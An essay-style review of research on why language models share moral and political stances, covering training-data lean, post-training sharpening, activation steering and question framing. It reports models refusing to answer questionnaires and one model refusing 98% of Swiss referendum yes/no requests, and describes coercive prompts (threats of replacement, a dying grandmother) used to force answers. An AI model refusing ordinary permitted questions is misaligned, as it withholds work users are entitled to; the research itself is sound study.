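Curry and colleagues quote the philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, who argued in 2010 that nobody knew whether every culture has moral norms. They said researchers had not shown that the norms in many cultures were moral in any rich sense, rather than customs or preferences. The 2019 survey only partly answers this objection, because its coders accepted almost any sign of approval, such as a description of an act as good, virtuous or a duty, as evidence that a culture considered the act moral.

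This objection matters less for explaining language models than it does in philosophy, because a model can learn from text that people approve of gratitude, whether or not the approval is moral in a strict sense. Prinz's main argument, that morality is not innate, also matters less here. He suggests that similar rules arise in different places because people everywhere face similar problems and no society is stable without some limits on violence. If so, the rules would still be in the training text.

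Objections about the content of the seven values are more serious for the universals view. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, psychologists who also commented on the 2019 article, describe an experiment in which two people worked to earn a sum of money and one did three times as much work as the other. The one who did more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, and the other thought it fairer to divide it equally. Curry and colleagues reply that the theory predicts this, since people will prefer whichever cooperative rule benefits them most. This protects the theory, but they also concede that two people who both value fairness can disagree about how to divide a single sum of money, which is much simpler than setting a national minimum wage.

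The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, asks whether the seven values leave room for autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. Curry and colleagues answer that autonomy may be part of a fulfilling life without being a moral value in their sense. The Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab* lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty among the moral values that the theory has yet to explain. Social liberals rely heavily on sympathy and liberty when they argue about family and sexuality, so the best-documented universals leave out much of what would support the models' socially liberal answers.

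The theory may support some conservative answers. Bloom doubted that cooperation could explain sexual morality, and Curry and colleagues responded with a list of hypotheses, most of which they have not yet tested. For example, disapproval of casual sex might protect the partnerships in which people raise children, and disapproval of eloping might protect the authority of parents who arrange marriages. If these hypotheses are correct, the values behind traditional sexual rules are as universal as the values behind any liberal policy.

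### Inheritance

In the simplest version of this view, language models agree because every large body of text reflects universal human values, so every model learns them. Novels, court reports and advice columns are full of people who approve of loyalty and condemn theft. A network that predicts text has to learn these attitudes, because a story about a man who robbed his mother continues differently from a story about a man who nursed her.

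Researchers observed this before current assistants existed. In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) used a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. They gave it questions such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?" with different actions filled in. For each question, they compared the model's scores for a positive and a negative reply, then averaged the differences for each action. They found that this procedure extracts judgments of right and wrong from human text. More recent research has looked inside larger networks. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that simple classifiers can detect moral categories in a model's internal states, which suggests that models form these categories without anyone labelling the text for them. The paper also cites findings that mostly English text skews models towards the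 values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Models therefore learn much more than the universals from their training text.

If models inherit their shared values from human writing, a base model should already have those values before any post-training, and models trained on Chinese, Arabic or English text should all have them. Models should also agree with each other where people agree and diverge where people diverge. The results on clear-cut and disputed moral scenarios fit this fairly well. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025), which studied how models judge people who help or refuse to help others, found a similar pattern. The models agreed remarkably well about cooperation with someone of good reputation, but they disagreed about cooperation with someone of bad reputation, and individual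 models were inconsistent. Helping such a person can be seen as generous or as rewarding a cheat, and approving of cooperation in general does not settle which.

Political questions raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose that 60% of people support a minimum wage, and let *V* stand for holding the universal values. Since practically everyone holds them, supporters and opponents alike,

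P(support | *V*) = P(support) = 60%.

Knowing that someone holds the universal values therefore doesn't help predict their answer to a contested question. A model that had inherited only these values would have no more reason to say yes than a randomly chosen person. Two such models would give the same answer about half the time, far less often than the models Barmettler tested seem to.

Inheritance alone therefore accounts only for thin values. Defenders of the universals view can reply, for example, that the models apply these values more impartially than most people do or reason about them more carefully, but each such reply adds a premise to the explanation.

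### Extension

According to the extension version, impartial reasoning widens the shared values until they support liberal conclusions. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer gave the classic account in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He starts from much the same evolved dispositions as Curry and colleagues: care for relatives, the exchange of favours and loyalty to a group. He argues that these dispositions become ethics when people have to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who wants a larger share of the meat cannot justify it by saying that the share would be his, because everyone else could say the same of theirs. He has to give a reason that others could accept, perhaps that he did more of the work, and in doing so he treats his own interests as one set among many.

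Singer argues that this kind of reasoning is difficult to contain. If my interests do not count for more than my neighbour's just because they are mine, it is hard to see why my tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's just because it is mine. He compares reasoning to an escalator that carries people further than they meant to go. He thinks such reasoning eventually leads to equal consideration for the interests of every being that can suffer, including animals.

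The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that much of the world has become more liberal over the last few centuries on slavery, torture, the status of women and wars of conquest. He uses "liberal" broadly, for an outlook that treats persons as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. He thinks the best explanation for this change is that people have gradually overcome their biases and come closer to moral truths that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Liberal values may instead have spread because people became richer, or because the countries that held these values were powerful.

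The argument might apply to language models because a model has no relatives, tribe or property to favour, so it might apply the shared values more evenly than a person would. If extension produces the lean, the lean should be strongest on questions about whose interests count, such as questions about foreigners, minorities and animals, and weaker on questions about how people who already count should divide things among themselves, such as the rate of corporation tax. Models should also justify their answers on impartial grounds. Barmettler's breakdown by policy area gives the first prediction little support, since the models showed no significant lean on ethics or foreign policy, though he had only a handful of questions on each.

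Extension requires the premise that impartiality should override partiality wherever the two conflict, and this premise is not itself a universal. Two of the seven values, family and group, are explicitly partial, and the codebook lists preferential treatment as an example of each. Participants in Fessler and colleagues' study cared less about wrongs committed far away. When Bloom mentioned utilitarians who see no special moral weight in kinship, Curry and colleagues described such views as outliers that do not represent humanity as a whole. Singer is a utilitarian, and he reaches his conclusions as much by correcting the common human attitude as by applying it.

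Impartial concern supports particular policies only when combined with a further premise. Huemer himself argues in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that governments have no special right to coerce people, and he defends a society without a state. By that reasoning, a legal minimum wage is an unjustified use of force. Impartial reasoning might therefore explain socially liberal answers more easily than economically left ones. Models could act on such premises even if the premises cannot be defended.

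The explanation also depends on whether models or people extended the shared values. If models extend them themselves, the universals help explain the agreement. But if people extended them over the past few centuries and models learned the results from modern books and websites, the models' answers come from the views of particular writers at a particular time. The universals would then be part of the history of those views, and the makeup of the training text would explain why models hold them.

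### Reasoning

The reasoning version explains the agreement by the models' capability. Calculators from different manufacturers give the same result for a long division because there is a correct result, so their agreement doesn't suggest a shared bias. If contested questions also have best answers, given the shared values and the facts, then more capable models should find these answers more often and so agree more often.

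A small amateur experiment, posted on an online forum, illustrates the idea. The experimenter asked five open-weight models, 20 times each, to advise a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. The experimenter presented the plan as a business case, ruled out legal consequences and told the models to reason from first principles without appealing to any existing consensus. The predicted conclusion was that the aliens' interests count against the plan. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, reached it in 50% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B in 55%, Llama 4 Scout in 70% and Qwen 3 32B in 80%. GPT-OSS 120B, which the experimenter ranked as the most capable of the five, refused every time. In another round, the experimenter threatened to replace any model that did not recommend the plan, and the rates were similar.

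These results are inconclusive, as the experimenter says. If the smallest model and Qwen were equally likely to reach the conclusion, a gap as large as 10 against 16 out of 20 would still arise about one time in ten. The experimenter alone classified the answers, knowing which result the hypothesis predicted. All five models had been through post-training, which could have taught them to object to slavery without any reasoning. The case is also hardly contested, because nearly everyone today rejects slavery.

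Larger studies have produced conflicting results. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Marwa Abdulhai and colleagues as finding that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences converge among models with higher test scores, which also seems to fit the reasoning version, although some of the convergence may only reflect more consistent answers. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most major developers a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, a rival to morality-as-cooperation that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Kirgis found that models rely on different foundations from one another and from a representative human sample, and that these differences grow as models become more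 capable. This is the opposite of what the reasoning version predicts, at least for the values that models start from.

A test of this view must separate better reasoning from consistency. The reasoning version predicts that agreement rises with capability even after researchers correct for unstable answers, and that it rises further when models have time to think. Agreement should also persist across large differences in training, just as calculators with different circuits give the same answers. Madur found a small increase in agreement when he switched on reasoning mode, which is in the predicted direction but too weak to rely on. Economists and philosophers have also reasoned about many of these questions for generations without converging, so a defender of this version has to claim that models reason better than these experts, or with less bias.

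The reasoning version also assumes that each contested question has one answer that good reasoning favours. Prinz rejects this assumption in *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, a popular essay in *Philosophy Now*. He defends relativism, the view that conflicting moral beliefs can both be true, so a socialist and a royalist may be equally right within their own moral outlooks. If he is correct, two models could reason without error from different starting points and still disagree. Their agreement on political questions would then have to come from a shared starting point, and the universal values are too general to provide one.

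## The view that shared training explains the agreement

Models may agree on political questions because their training is similar. On this view, companies that never exchange data still collect similar text, and that text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning writing, so every base model acquires a similar tilt. Post-training then strengthens the tilt, so an answer that the base model gave somewhat more often than its opposite becomes the one the assistant gives nearly every time.

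Most companies keep their training data secret, so the first part of this explanation is hard to check. A few developers publish theirs, and researchers have used these datasets to measure their political content directly.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) analysed six datasets used to train three open models. The researchers chose these models because their pretraining data do not overlap. Four of the datasets belong to OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Dolma 3 supplied most of its pretraining text, and Dolmino 3 is a smaller, more carefully filtered collection for the last tenth of pretraining. The other two of these four are the example answers and the preference judgments from post-training. The remaining datasets are RefinedWeb, the pretraining text of Falcon2,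 and the Pile, the pretraining text of Pythia.

They sampled up to 500,000 documents from each dataset and removed code, mathematics and text in other languages. Two language models then labelled each remaining document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, a category that included both apolitical and centrist text.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
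|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference judgments | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

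Political text makes up about 5.4% of the pretraining data and 2.5% of the post-training data, but it leans left in all six datasets, and much more strongly in the two post-training datasets. The example answers for the previous generation, OLMo 2, leaned left even more strongly, with almost 12 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

Language models may share the lean they are being used to measure, so Ceron and colleagues checked the models' labels against human ratings of 2,923 news articles. The labelling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and usually labelled the rest neutral. The real imbalance could therefore be larger than the table shows.

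As a second check, the researchers counted how many of the political documents came from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets. In the three datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from outlets on the researchers' list. The makeup of the list weakens this evidence, because 74 of its 94 outlets were classed as left-leaning. The labelling instructions also defined left and right by the positions of the American parties, so a European conservative's defence of public health insurance might count as left-leaning.

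The ratios also don't show how writers answer a particular question, because left-leaning and right-leaning documents are partly about different topics. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents more often discuss taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A corpus could contain twice as much left-leaning text as right-leaning text and still be evenly divided on the minimum wage.

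### Stances on eight issues

Ceron and colleagues therefore measured the stance of each dataset on eight policy issues. A language model labelled documents as supporting a policy, opposing it or neither, and the researchers calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing),

which runs from −1 to 1. To measure the stances of the models, they used 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. They varied the wording of each statement and of the instructions around it and sampled 30 replies to each version, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. A model that always takes the same side scores close to 1 or −1, and one that wavers scores close to 0.

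The text in all six datasets leaned left on all eight issues. It favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society (civil rights and equality for women and minorities) and an open foreign policy. It opposed free-market economics, cuts in public spending, limits on migration and tougher law and order. Stances correlated at 0.96 on average among the four pretraining datasets, and at 0.88 on average between models and their training data. The weakest correlation between a model and its training data, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, was not statistically significant. Pythia also gave many invalid answers.

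Both averages depend partly on how the researchers named the issues. Four of the names describe left-wing policies and four describe right-wing ones, so any two sources that lean left on every issue will have positive scores on the same four issues and negative scores on the other four. That alone produces a high correlation. With leans of the size found in RefinedWeb and the Pile, the correlation would be about 0.8 even if the strength of the lean on each issue were unrelated between the two sources.

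Scoring every issue in the left-wing direction removes this effect. The correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile, calculated from their published document counts, is still 0.98. The two collections have no documents in common but lean left by almost the same amount on each issue, which strongly supports the claim that separate companies can end up with politically similar text.

The figure of 0.88 for data and models is less impressive, because it is not far above 0.8. It is good evidence that the data and the models both lean left, but much weaker evidence that a model leans furthest left on the issues where its data do. The estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only eight issues. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The researchers cite a 2025 study by Shanshan Xu and colleagues that found a similar link between training data and models' opinions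 on US Supreme Court cases.

The study covers only English text, and the researchers stress that the association they found does not establish a cause. They did not train a new model on altered data to see whether its answers changed. Someone who thinks that good reasoning leads to left-wing answers could reply that writers and models reached those answers independently.

### From a modest majority to near-unanimity

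Even if all models learned from the same slightly left-leaning text, they would not necessarily agree often. Dolma 3 shows why. Its sample contains 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones, so 64% of the political documents lean left. Suppose two models answer each contested question by picking a side at random, choosing the left 64% of the time. They will agree on

0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 54%

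of the questions, barely more than if they tossed coins. But if both models always give the majority answer, they will agree every time, although the text has not changed. Sharpening is this change from giving an answer in proportion to its frequency to giving the most common answer nearly every time.

This example only illustrates the arithmetic. Models do not answer by drawing a document from their training data, and the majority is larger on some issues than on others. But the example shows that a modest lean toward one view in the training text can produce very high agreement if something amplifies it.

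Lowering the temperature setting sharpens a model's answers. A model that chooses the left answer with odds *r* at a temperature of 1 chooses it with odds *r*^(1/*T*) at temperature *T*. Odds of 1.77 to 1 mean 64% left answers at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, the share rises to 76%, and two such models agree 63% of the time. At *T* = 0.25, the share is 91% and agreement is 83%. Both figures reach 100% at zero, the setting Barmettler used, so some of the close agreement he measured may come from that choice.

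Post-training can sharpen answers permanently. OLMo 3's developers used a method called direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of replies that raters preferred. Suppose raters who compare a left-wing reply with a right-wing one choose the left-wing reply with probability *q*. If training ran until it could improve no further, the result would be

new odds = old odds × (*q* / (1 − *q*))^(1/β),

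where β controls how close the tuned model must stay to the original. A common value is 0.1. If raters prefer the left-wing reply just 55% of the time, the odds rise from 1.77 to about 13, and the share of left answers rises from 64% to 93%. Two models tuned in this way would agree 87% of the time. Real training usually stops earlier, so the effect would be smaller.

A weakness of this explanation is that post-training magnifies whatever tilt the raters have, so it makes models more alike only if raters at different companies tilt the same way. By the same formula, if a second company's raters prefer the right-wing reply 55% of the time, its model will give the left answer only 19% of the time, and the two companies' models will agree on about a quarter of the questions. OLMo's post-training data lean heavily to the left, but they come from one developer, so they don't establish that other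 companies' data lean the same way.

### Base models and tuned models

Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces the lean. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as the tuned versions on every issue, though its stances were weaker. They conclude that pretraining largely determines the direction of the lean. However, another study found hardly any lean in base models.

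Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, tested 11 models with 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They presented each statement in its original wording, as a paraphrase and in a version that expressed the opposite political view. They also varied how they asked for a reply, and nearly always let the model answer in its own words. A classifier then labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

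To score a model, the researchers took the share of right-wing statements it agreed with and subtracted the share it disagreed with. They did the same for left-wing statements, then subtracted the left-wing result from the right-wing one and halved the difference. The score runs from −1 (always left-wing) to 1 (always right-wing). A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for a political opinion.

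The base models all scored around zero overall. The tuned versions were further left in all three open model families (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral). Even the most biased model was only about halfway to the left-libertarian extreme, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was close to the centre.

Erratic answers can make a model's lean look smaller than it is, as with small models on the Wahl-O-Mat. If a model with a score of −0.4 answered at random half the time, its score would shrink to −0.2. Base models often fail to answer the question at all, so their scores probably understate whatever lean they have.

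The two studies measured different things, which partly reconciles them. Faulborn and colleagues measured the strength of the lean, while Ceron and colleagues calculated correlations, which depend only on the pattern of stances across issues. If every stance were half as strong, the correlation would stay the same. Both studies could therefore be right if pretraining gives models a weak lean and tuning makes it strong.

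The political leaning of base models is still uncertain, though. Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when Faulborn and colleagues asked for its opinion, and far right when they asked it to please respond to the same statements. In the other study, OLMo 3's base model and Falcon2 each had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and Pythia had none on four. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in which base models leaned conservative and models tuned on human preferences moved left.

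Free-form writing shows more clearly how much tuning adds. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado asked 24 models to write about European politics and had another language model rate how positively they described different parties and ideologies, from −1 to 1. The base models described left-leaning parties slightly more favourably than right-leaning ones (0.09 against −0.04). For the conversational models, the gap was over four times as large (0.71 against 0.15). The gap for mainstream ideologies doubled, from 0.27 in the base models to 0.55 in the conversational ones. The base models' policy recommendations for the European Union were also mildly left of centre. Across all the models, over 80% of recommendations contained left-leaning proposals. Rozado warns that base models often wrote incoherently, which adds noise to these estimates.

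There is also some evidence that tuning narrows the range of answers, as sharpening requires. When Faulborn and colleagues asked questions in different ways, the tuned models other than GPT-3.5 changed their answers less than base models did. OLMo 3 also took its side more consistently after tuning. But this evidence is indirect. Tuned models are better at following instructions, so they would answer more consistently even if tuning had not sharpened their political views. The example answers used to tune OLMo also lean further left than its pretraining text, so the model may have learned a stronger lean from them. A direct test would compare how often the base model and the tuned model choose each side when both give valid answers, ideally on an issue where the training text leans right, because sharpening should then make the tuned model choose the right-wing answer more often.

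### The argument from Chinese models

Barmettler thinks post-training is the most likely cause of the agreement, partly because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire when he asked in German. He argues that this counts against pretraining data as the cause. The argument assumes that companies in different countries train on text with different political leanings.

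The close match between RefinedWeb and the Pile weakens that assumption, because it suggests that a Chinese company could collect its own text and still get much the same lean. This is most plausible if much of that text comes from the English-language web. But Ceron and colleagues compared only English corpora, so they did not show that Chinese text has the same lean.

The argument also applies to post-training, because Chinese and Western companies write or buy their example answers and preference judgments separately too. If separate pretraining data should have made the models differ, so should separate post-training data. Barmettler suggests that a common aim of making models helpful and harmless may have pushed them in the same direction. That could be right, but then the models agree because companies reward similar things, and similar pretraining text could also have produced agreement.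 The agreement between Chinese and Western models therefore doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training matters more.

### Law and order

Law and order is a useful test because models should take different stances on it under the training explanation than under a simple version of the universals view. Respect for superiors and respect for property are among the seven universal values, and police and courts enforce both, so models that applied these values directly to politics should clearly favour tougher policing. If models instead reproduce the lean of their training text, their stance should be weak, because the text is closely divided.

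In RefinedWeb, 57% of the documents that take a side on law and order oppose tougher measures, and in the Pile 58% do. On environmental protection, the shares in support are 79% and 77%. Ceron and colleagues found that models other than Pythia also had very weak stances on law and order. Barmettler likewise found no significant lean on security, and most of Sakhawat and colleagues' models slightly favoured authority. Barmettler also cites a 2024 study by Tanise Ceron and other colleagues in which models leaned right on law and order but left on welfare and the environment.

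These results favour the training explanation over the simple version of the universals view. They are less of a problem for a more careful version, in which models weigh several universal values against one another. Law and order also involves the fair treatment of suspects and the risk that police will abuse their power, so someone who holds this version could also expect models to take a weak stance on it.

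The match between text and models also has exceptions. RefinedWeb and the Pile are even more evenly divided on migration than on law and order, with about 54% of documents opposing restrictions. Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, tended to oppose restrictions, while Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, slightly favoured them. OLMo 3's preference data leaned more strongly to one side on law and order than its pretraining text did, but the models tuned on those data still leaned only weakly. The lean of the text predicts the models' answers on average, but not reliably on each issue.

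The case of law and order also shows that training sharpens majorities only partially. If it turned every majority into near-unanimity, a 57% majority against tougher measures would have become a firm stance. Squaring the odds, for example, turns a majority of 79% into 93%, but a majority of 57% into only 64%. With partial sharpening like this, models would agree closely on questions where the text is lopsided but still waver where it is nearly balanced.

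### Changing a model's politics

If training causes the lean, further training should be able to move it. Rozado did this by training a conversational model further on politically skewed text to make two experimental versions, Rightwing GPT and Leftwing GPT. When he asked for housing policies, most ordinary models' answers emphasised social housing and rent control, while Rightwing GPT's focused on developers, supply and new construction. Its energy recommendations also included nuclear energy, a term that was not among the ordinary models' most frequent words on the subject.

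In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of ordinary people who meet to deliberate on a public issue. They simulated the assembly with a language model. Each simulated citizen had an age, sex, occupation, income and other characteristics from US census data, and an equal chance of being a Democrat or a Republican. The citizens voted on pairs of outcomes, and the researchers trained the model to choose each outcome as often as the citizens did. For a pair in which a share *p* of the citizens chose outcome A, training minimised

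−*p* log *P*(A) − (1 − *p*) log *P*(B),

where *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the model's probabilities of choosing each outcome. The loss is lowest when *P*(A) = *p*. If the citizens split 55 to 45, the model should split its answers 55 to 45 too, which is the opposite of sharpening.

The researchers report that this reduced political bias and that the effect carried over to new scenarios. But they partly shaped the votes that served as the target, because they told simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These instructions may have corrected for a left-wing lean in the model that played the citizens, but they also mean that the votes are not a neutral record of American opinion.

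Gurgurov and colleagues changed a model's answers without any further training, by a technique called activation steering. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and its attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a text. For each head, they averaged its activity on liberal texts and on conservative texts, and took the direction *v* from one average to the other. While the model was answering, they added

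α × σ × *v*

to the output of the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) that best distinguished the two kinds of text. Here σ adjusts for how much each head's activity normally varies, and α sets the strength of the push.

Pushing the model in one direction moved its Political Compass position to the left, and pushing it in the other moved it to the right, for all 11 phrasings of the question. Directions calculated from English texts also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The model still answered almost every item in English, but in Turkish a push in the liberal direction raised the number of refusals and irrelevant answers from about 1 to 33 of the 62 items, so the intervention sometimes also impaired the model's ability to answer.

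These experiments show that what a model has learned about the world does not fix its usual left-leaning answers, but they leave open where those answers came from. A defender of the reasoning version could also point out that rewiring a calculator to give wrong answers does not make its original answers arbitrary. Ceron and colleagues add that earlier attempts at steering made models only slightly less left-leaning, so the lean may be easier to shift a little than to reverse.

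A stronger test of the universals view would check whether a model's general moral judgments stay the same when its politics change. If Rightwing GPT's answers still condemned theft, approved of returning favours and held that parents should care for their children, then the same thin values would be compatible with opposite thick stances in a single model. Rozado compared only the political content of the texts. Gurgurov and colleagues counted refusals and irrelevant answers, but did not report testing moral judgments. The headline results of the citizen-assembly experiment also concern political bias and new scenarios, not whether basic moral judgments stayed the same. Researchers could run the test by giving a model Scherrer and colleagues' 687 clear-cut moral scenarios before and after steering its politics.

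## The view that the agreement depends on how the question is asked

Both explanations so far assume that models really take similar positions on contested questions. Most of the evidence for this comes from questionnaires that make a model choose one of a few fixed answers. If models answer differently when they write an essay, vote on a bill or are free not to take sides, they may share fewer thick stances than the questionnaires suggest.

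### Removing the forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made an early and influential case for this view. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, and in ten of them the researchers had pressed the model to pick one of the four answers. Röttger and colleagues gave the test's 62 propositions to ten models without that pressure. Three of the four GPT models never picked an answer, and the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked one for 76% of the propositions. In 95 of 100 sampled responses without a valid answer, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion, and in 63 they argued for both sides.

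The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, including a warning that if the model did not choose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, so the questionnaire could place it on the map only if someone found a better way to make it choose. Its position would then partly reflect that method.

Small changes in wording also shifted the models' scores. Asking Mistral how it "perceives" the propositions, rather than for its "perspective", moved its economic score from −3.6 to −6.0. GPT-3.5 moved by a similar amount under other wordings, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. On individual propositions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself at least once in 23 of 62 cases, and Mistral in 14. This test is strict, since one differing answer in ten counts as a contradiction, but it shows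 that a model's overall position can be stable even when its answers to individual propositions vary.

In the last experiment, the same two models were asked to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts that took a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, a model that had mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format mostly disagreed in these texts. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were to the right.

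However, all of these reversals went from agreement to disagreement. A model moves to the right when it disagrees with a left-wing proposition and to the left when it disagrees with a right-wing one, so the shift depends on which propositions the models had agreed with. The models may have agreed too readily with multiple-choice items, or disagreed too readily in essays, without any change in political direction. The experiment shows that the format changes many answers, but it is weaker evidence that models are further right than the questionnaires suggest.

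### More wordings and more realistic requests

Later studies with newer models found that wording had less effect, at least on average scores. In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, the opening line explained less than 2% of the variation. Researchers have also become more careful in their claims. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses the Political Compass, presents its results as evidence about positions on that test, not about unconstrained political reasoning.

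Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of wording, *IssueBench*, using writing requests instead of a questionnaire. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as for a blog post or a poem, from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They combined every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative framing of each issue, which gave 2.49 million prompts. They then ran a sample of 1,000 templates on eight models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, with five replies per prompt. Another language model rated each reply from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable towards the issue.

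When the request named an issue neutrally, such as "capitalism", at least half of each model's texts took the same stance on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues, depending on the model. These texts took a side on 91 to 111 issues (43% to 52% of the total) and were neutral or ambivalent on 55 to 76.

Twenty-five of the issues are not contested. They concern crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, where a thin universal is enough to produce a negative text. Even if a model took a side on all 25, it would still have taken a side on 66 to 86 of the other 187. The study found very similar stances across models on the vast majority of issues, and on a subset of 20, every model was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters in the United States.

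This is the best evidence that agreement is more than a product of multiple-choice questions, because the requests resemble what people actually ask for and nobody told the models to take a side. It also suggests that fixed options exaggerate the agreement on thick stances, since they force a model to pick a side even when it would have written a balanced text. The models date from 2024, and one of them also rated the texts. In a check against human labels, however, it almost never rated a favourable text as unfavourable.

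In a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors, both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' discussions of contentious topics (reported in Harrison, 2025). Many of the models could give more neutral answers when prompted to.

### Voting in Swiss referendums

Barmettler's study of Swiss referendums is the strongest evidence that the direction of the agreement can change. Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and receive an official booklet that explains each proposal. Barmettler used 48 of these votes, on subjects such as taxes, health care, immigration and energy. He gave nine leading models the summary from the booklet and told them to answer only yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of these requests, which left eight models.

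For comparison, he used the official voting recommendations of six parties. For each model, he calculated the rank correlation between the parties' positions from left to right and the model's agreement with them. The correlation is −1 if agreement falls with every step to the right and +1 if it rises with every step. The average was −0.77 on the Smartvote questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums. All eight models had a higher correlation on the referendums.

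A model can have a positive correlation without leaning right. Suppose a model agrees with the six parties, from left to right, on 60%, 55%, 65%, 80%, 75% and 50% of the votes. It is closest to the centre and furthest from the right-most party, yet its correlation is still positive, at 0.03. Barmettler found a similar pattern. Five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party, and none of the positive correlations was statistically significant. The left-wing lean clearly disappeared, but the data do not establish a right-wing one. A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether its referendum votes were closer to the left or the right.

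Two models voted No almost regardless of the proposal, xAI's Grok 4.20 on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%. Grok rejected 91% of the 23 proposals that Barmettler classified as progressive and 94% of the 17 he classified as conservative, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. A model that nearly always votes No will agree with each party about as often as that party recommends No, so its agreement with the parties shows very little about its politics.

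Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when they are given a specific bill with costs. Because left-wing parties support change more often, a cautious model will agree with them less often without becoming more conservative in any other sense. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but it fits the other six models less well, since they voted Yes on 45% to 65% of the proposals. The contrast between principles and bills is also less sharp than he suggests. Smartvote's question about a minimum wage of CHF 4,000 is quite specific, and the models were given arguments for and against it, whereas the referendum summaries included no such arguments.

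Barmettler acknowledges that eight models is a small sample and that moving from four possible answers to two lowers the agreement scores. But the change of scale is unlikely to explain the move to the centre. Scoring by squared differences favours parties whose members give mild answers, and Barmettler notes that these tend to be centrist parties. A yes-or-no format removes that advantage, so by itself it should have shifted agreement away from the centre.

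Memorisation is a bigger problem than he allows. He argues that even perfect memory of the results would not explain the move to the centre, because the results do not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that remembered every result would agree most with the parties that had won most often, and parties near the middle of the electorate are likely to win often. GPT-5.4 matched 47 of the 48 results, so it agrees with each party almost exactly as often as that party was on the winning side.

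The close votes make memorisation more plausible. On the 13 referendums in which the winning side received 55% or less, two models matched 12 results each. Coin tosses would do that well less than once in 500 attempts. A model that answered like the median Swiss voter could also do it, but memorised news reports are a simpler explanation. Barmettler's before-and-after comparison cannot rule out memorisation, because only eight votes took place after the release of Command A or Llama 4 Maverick. The other models' weaker results on close votes suggest that memorisation explains less of their behaviour.

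### Voting on parliamentary motions

The left-wing lean does not always disappear when models are asked about concrete proposals. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, and compared the results with the votes of 9 to 15 parties in each country. Models had to vote for or against each motion, though in Spain they could also abstain. In all three countries, they agreed most with left-wing, green and social democratic parties and least with conservative and far-right ones.

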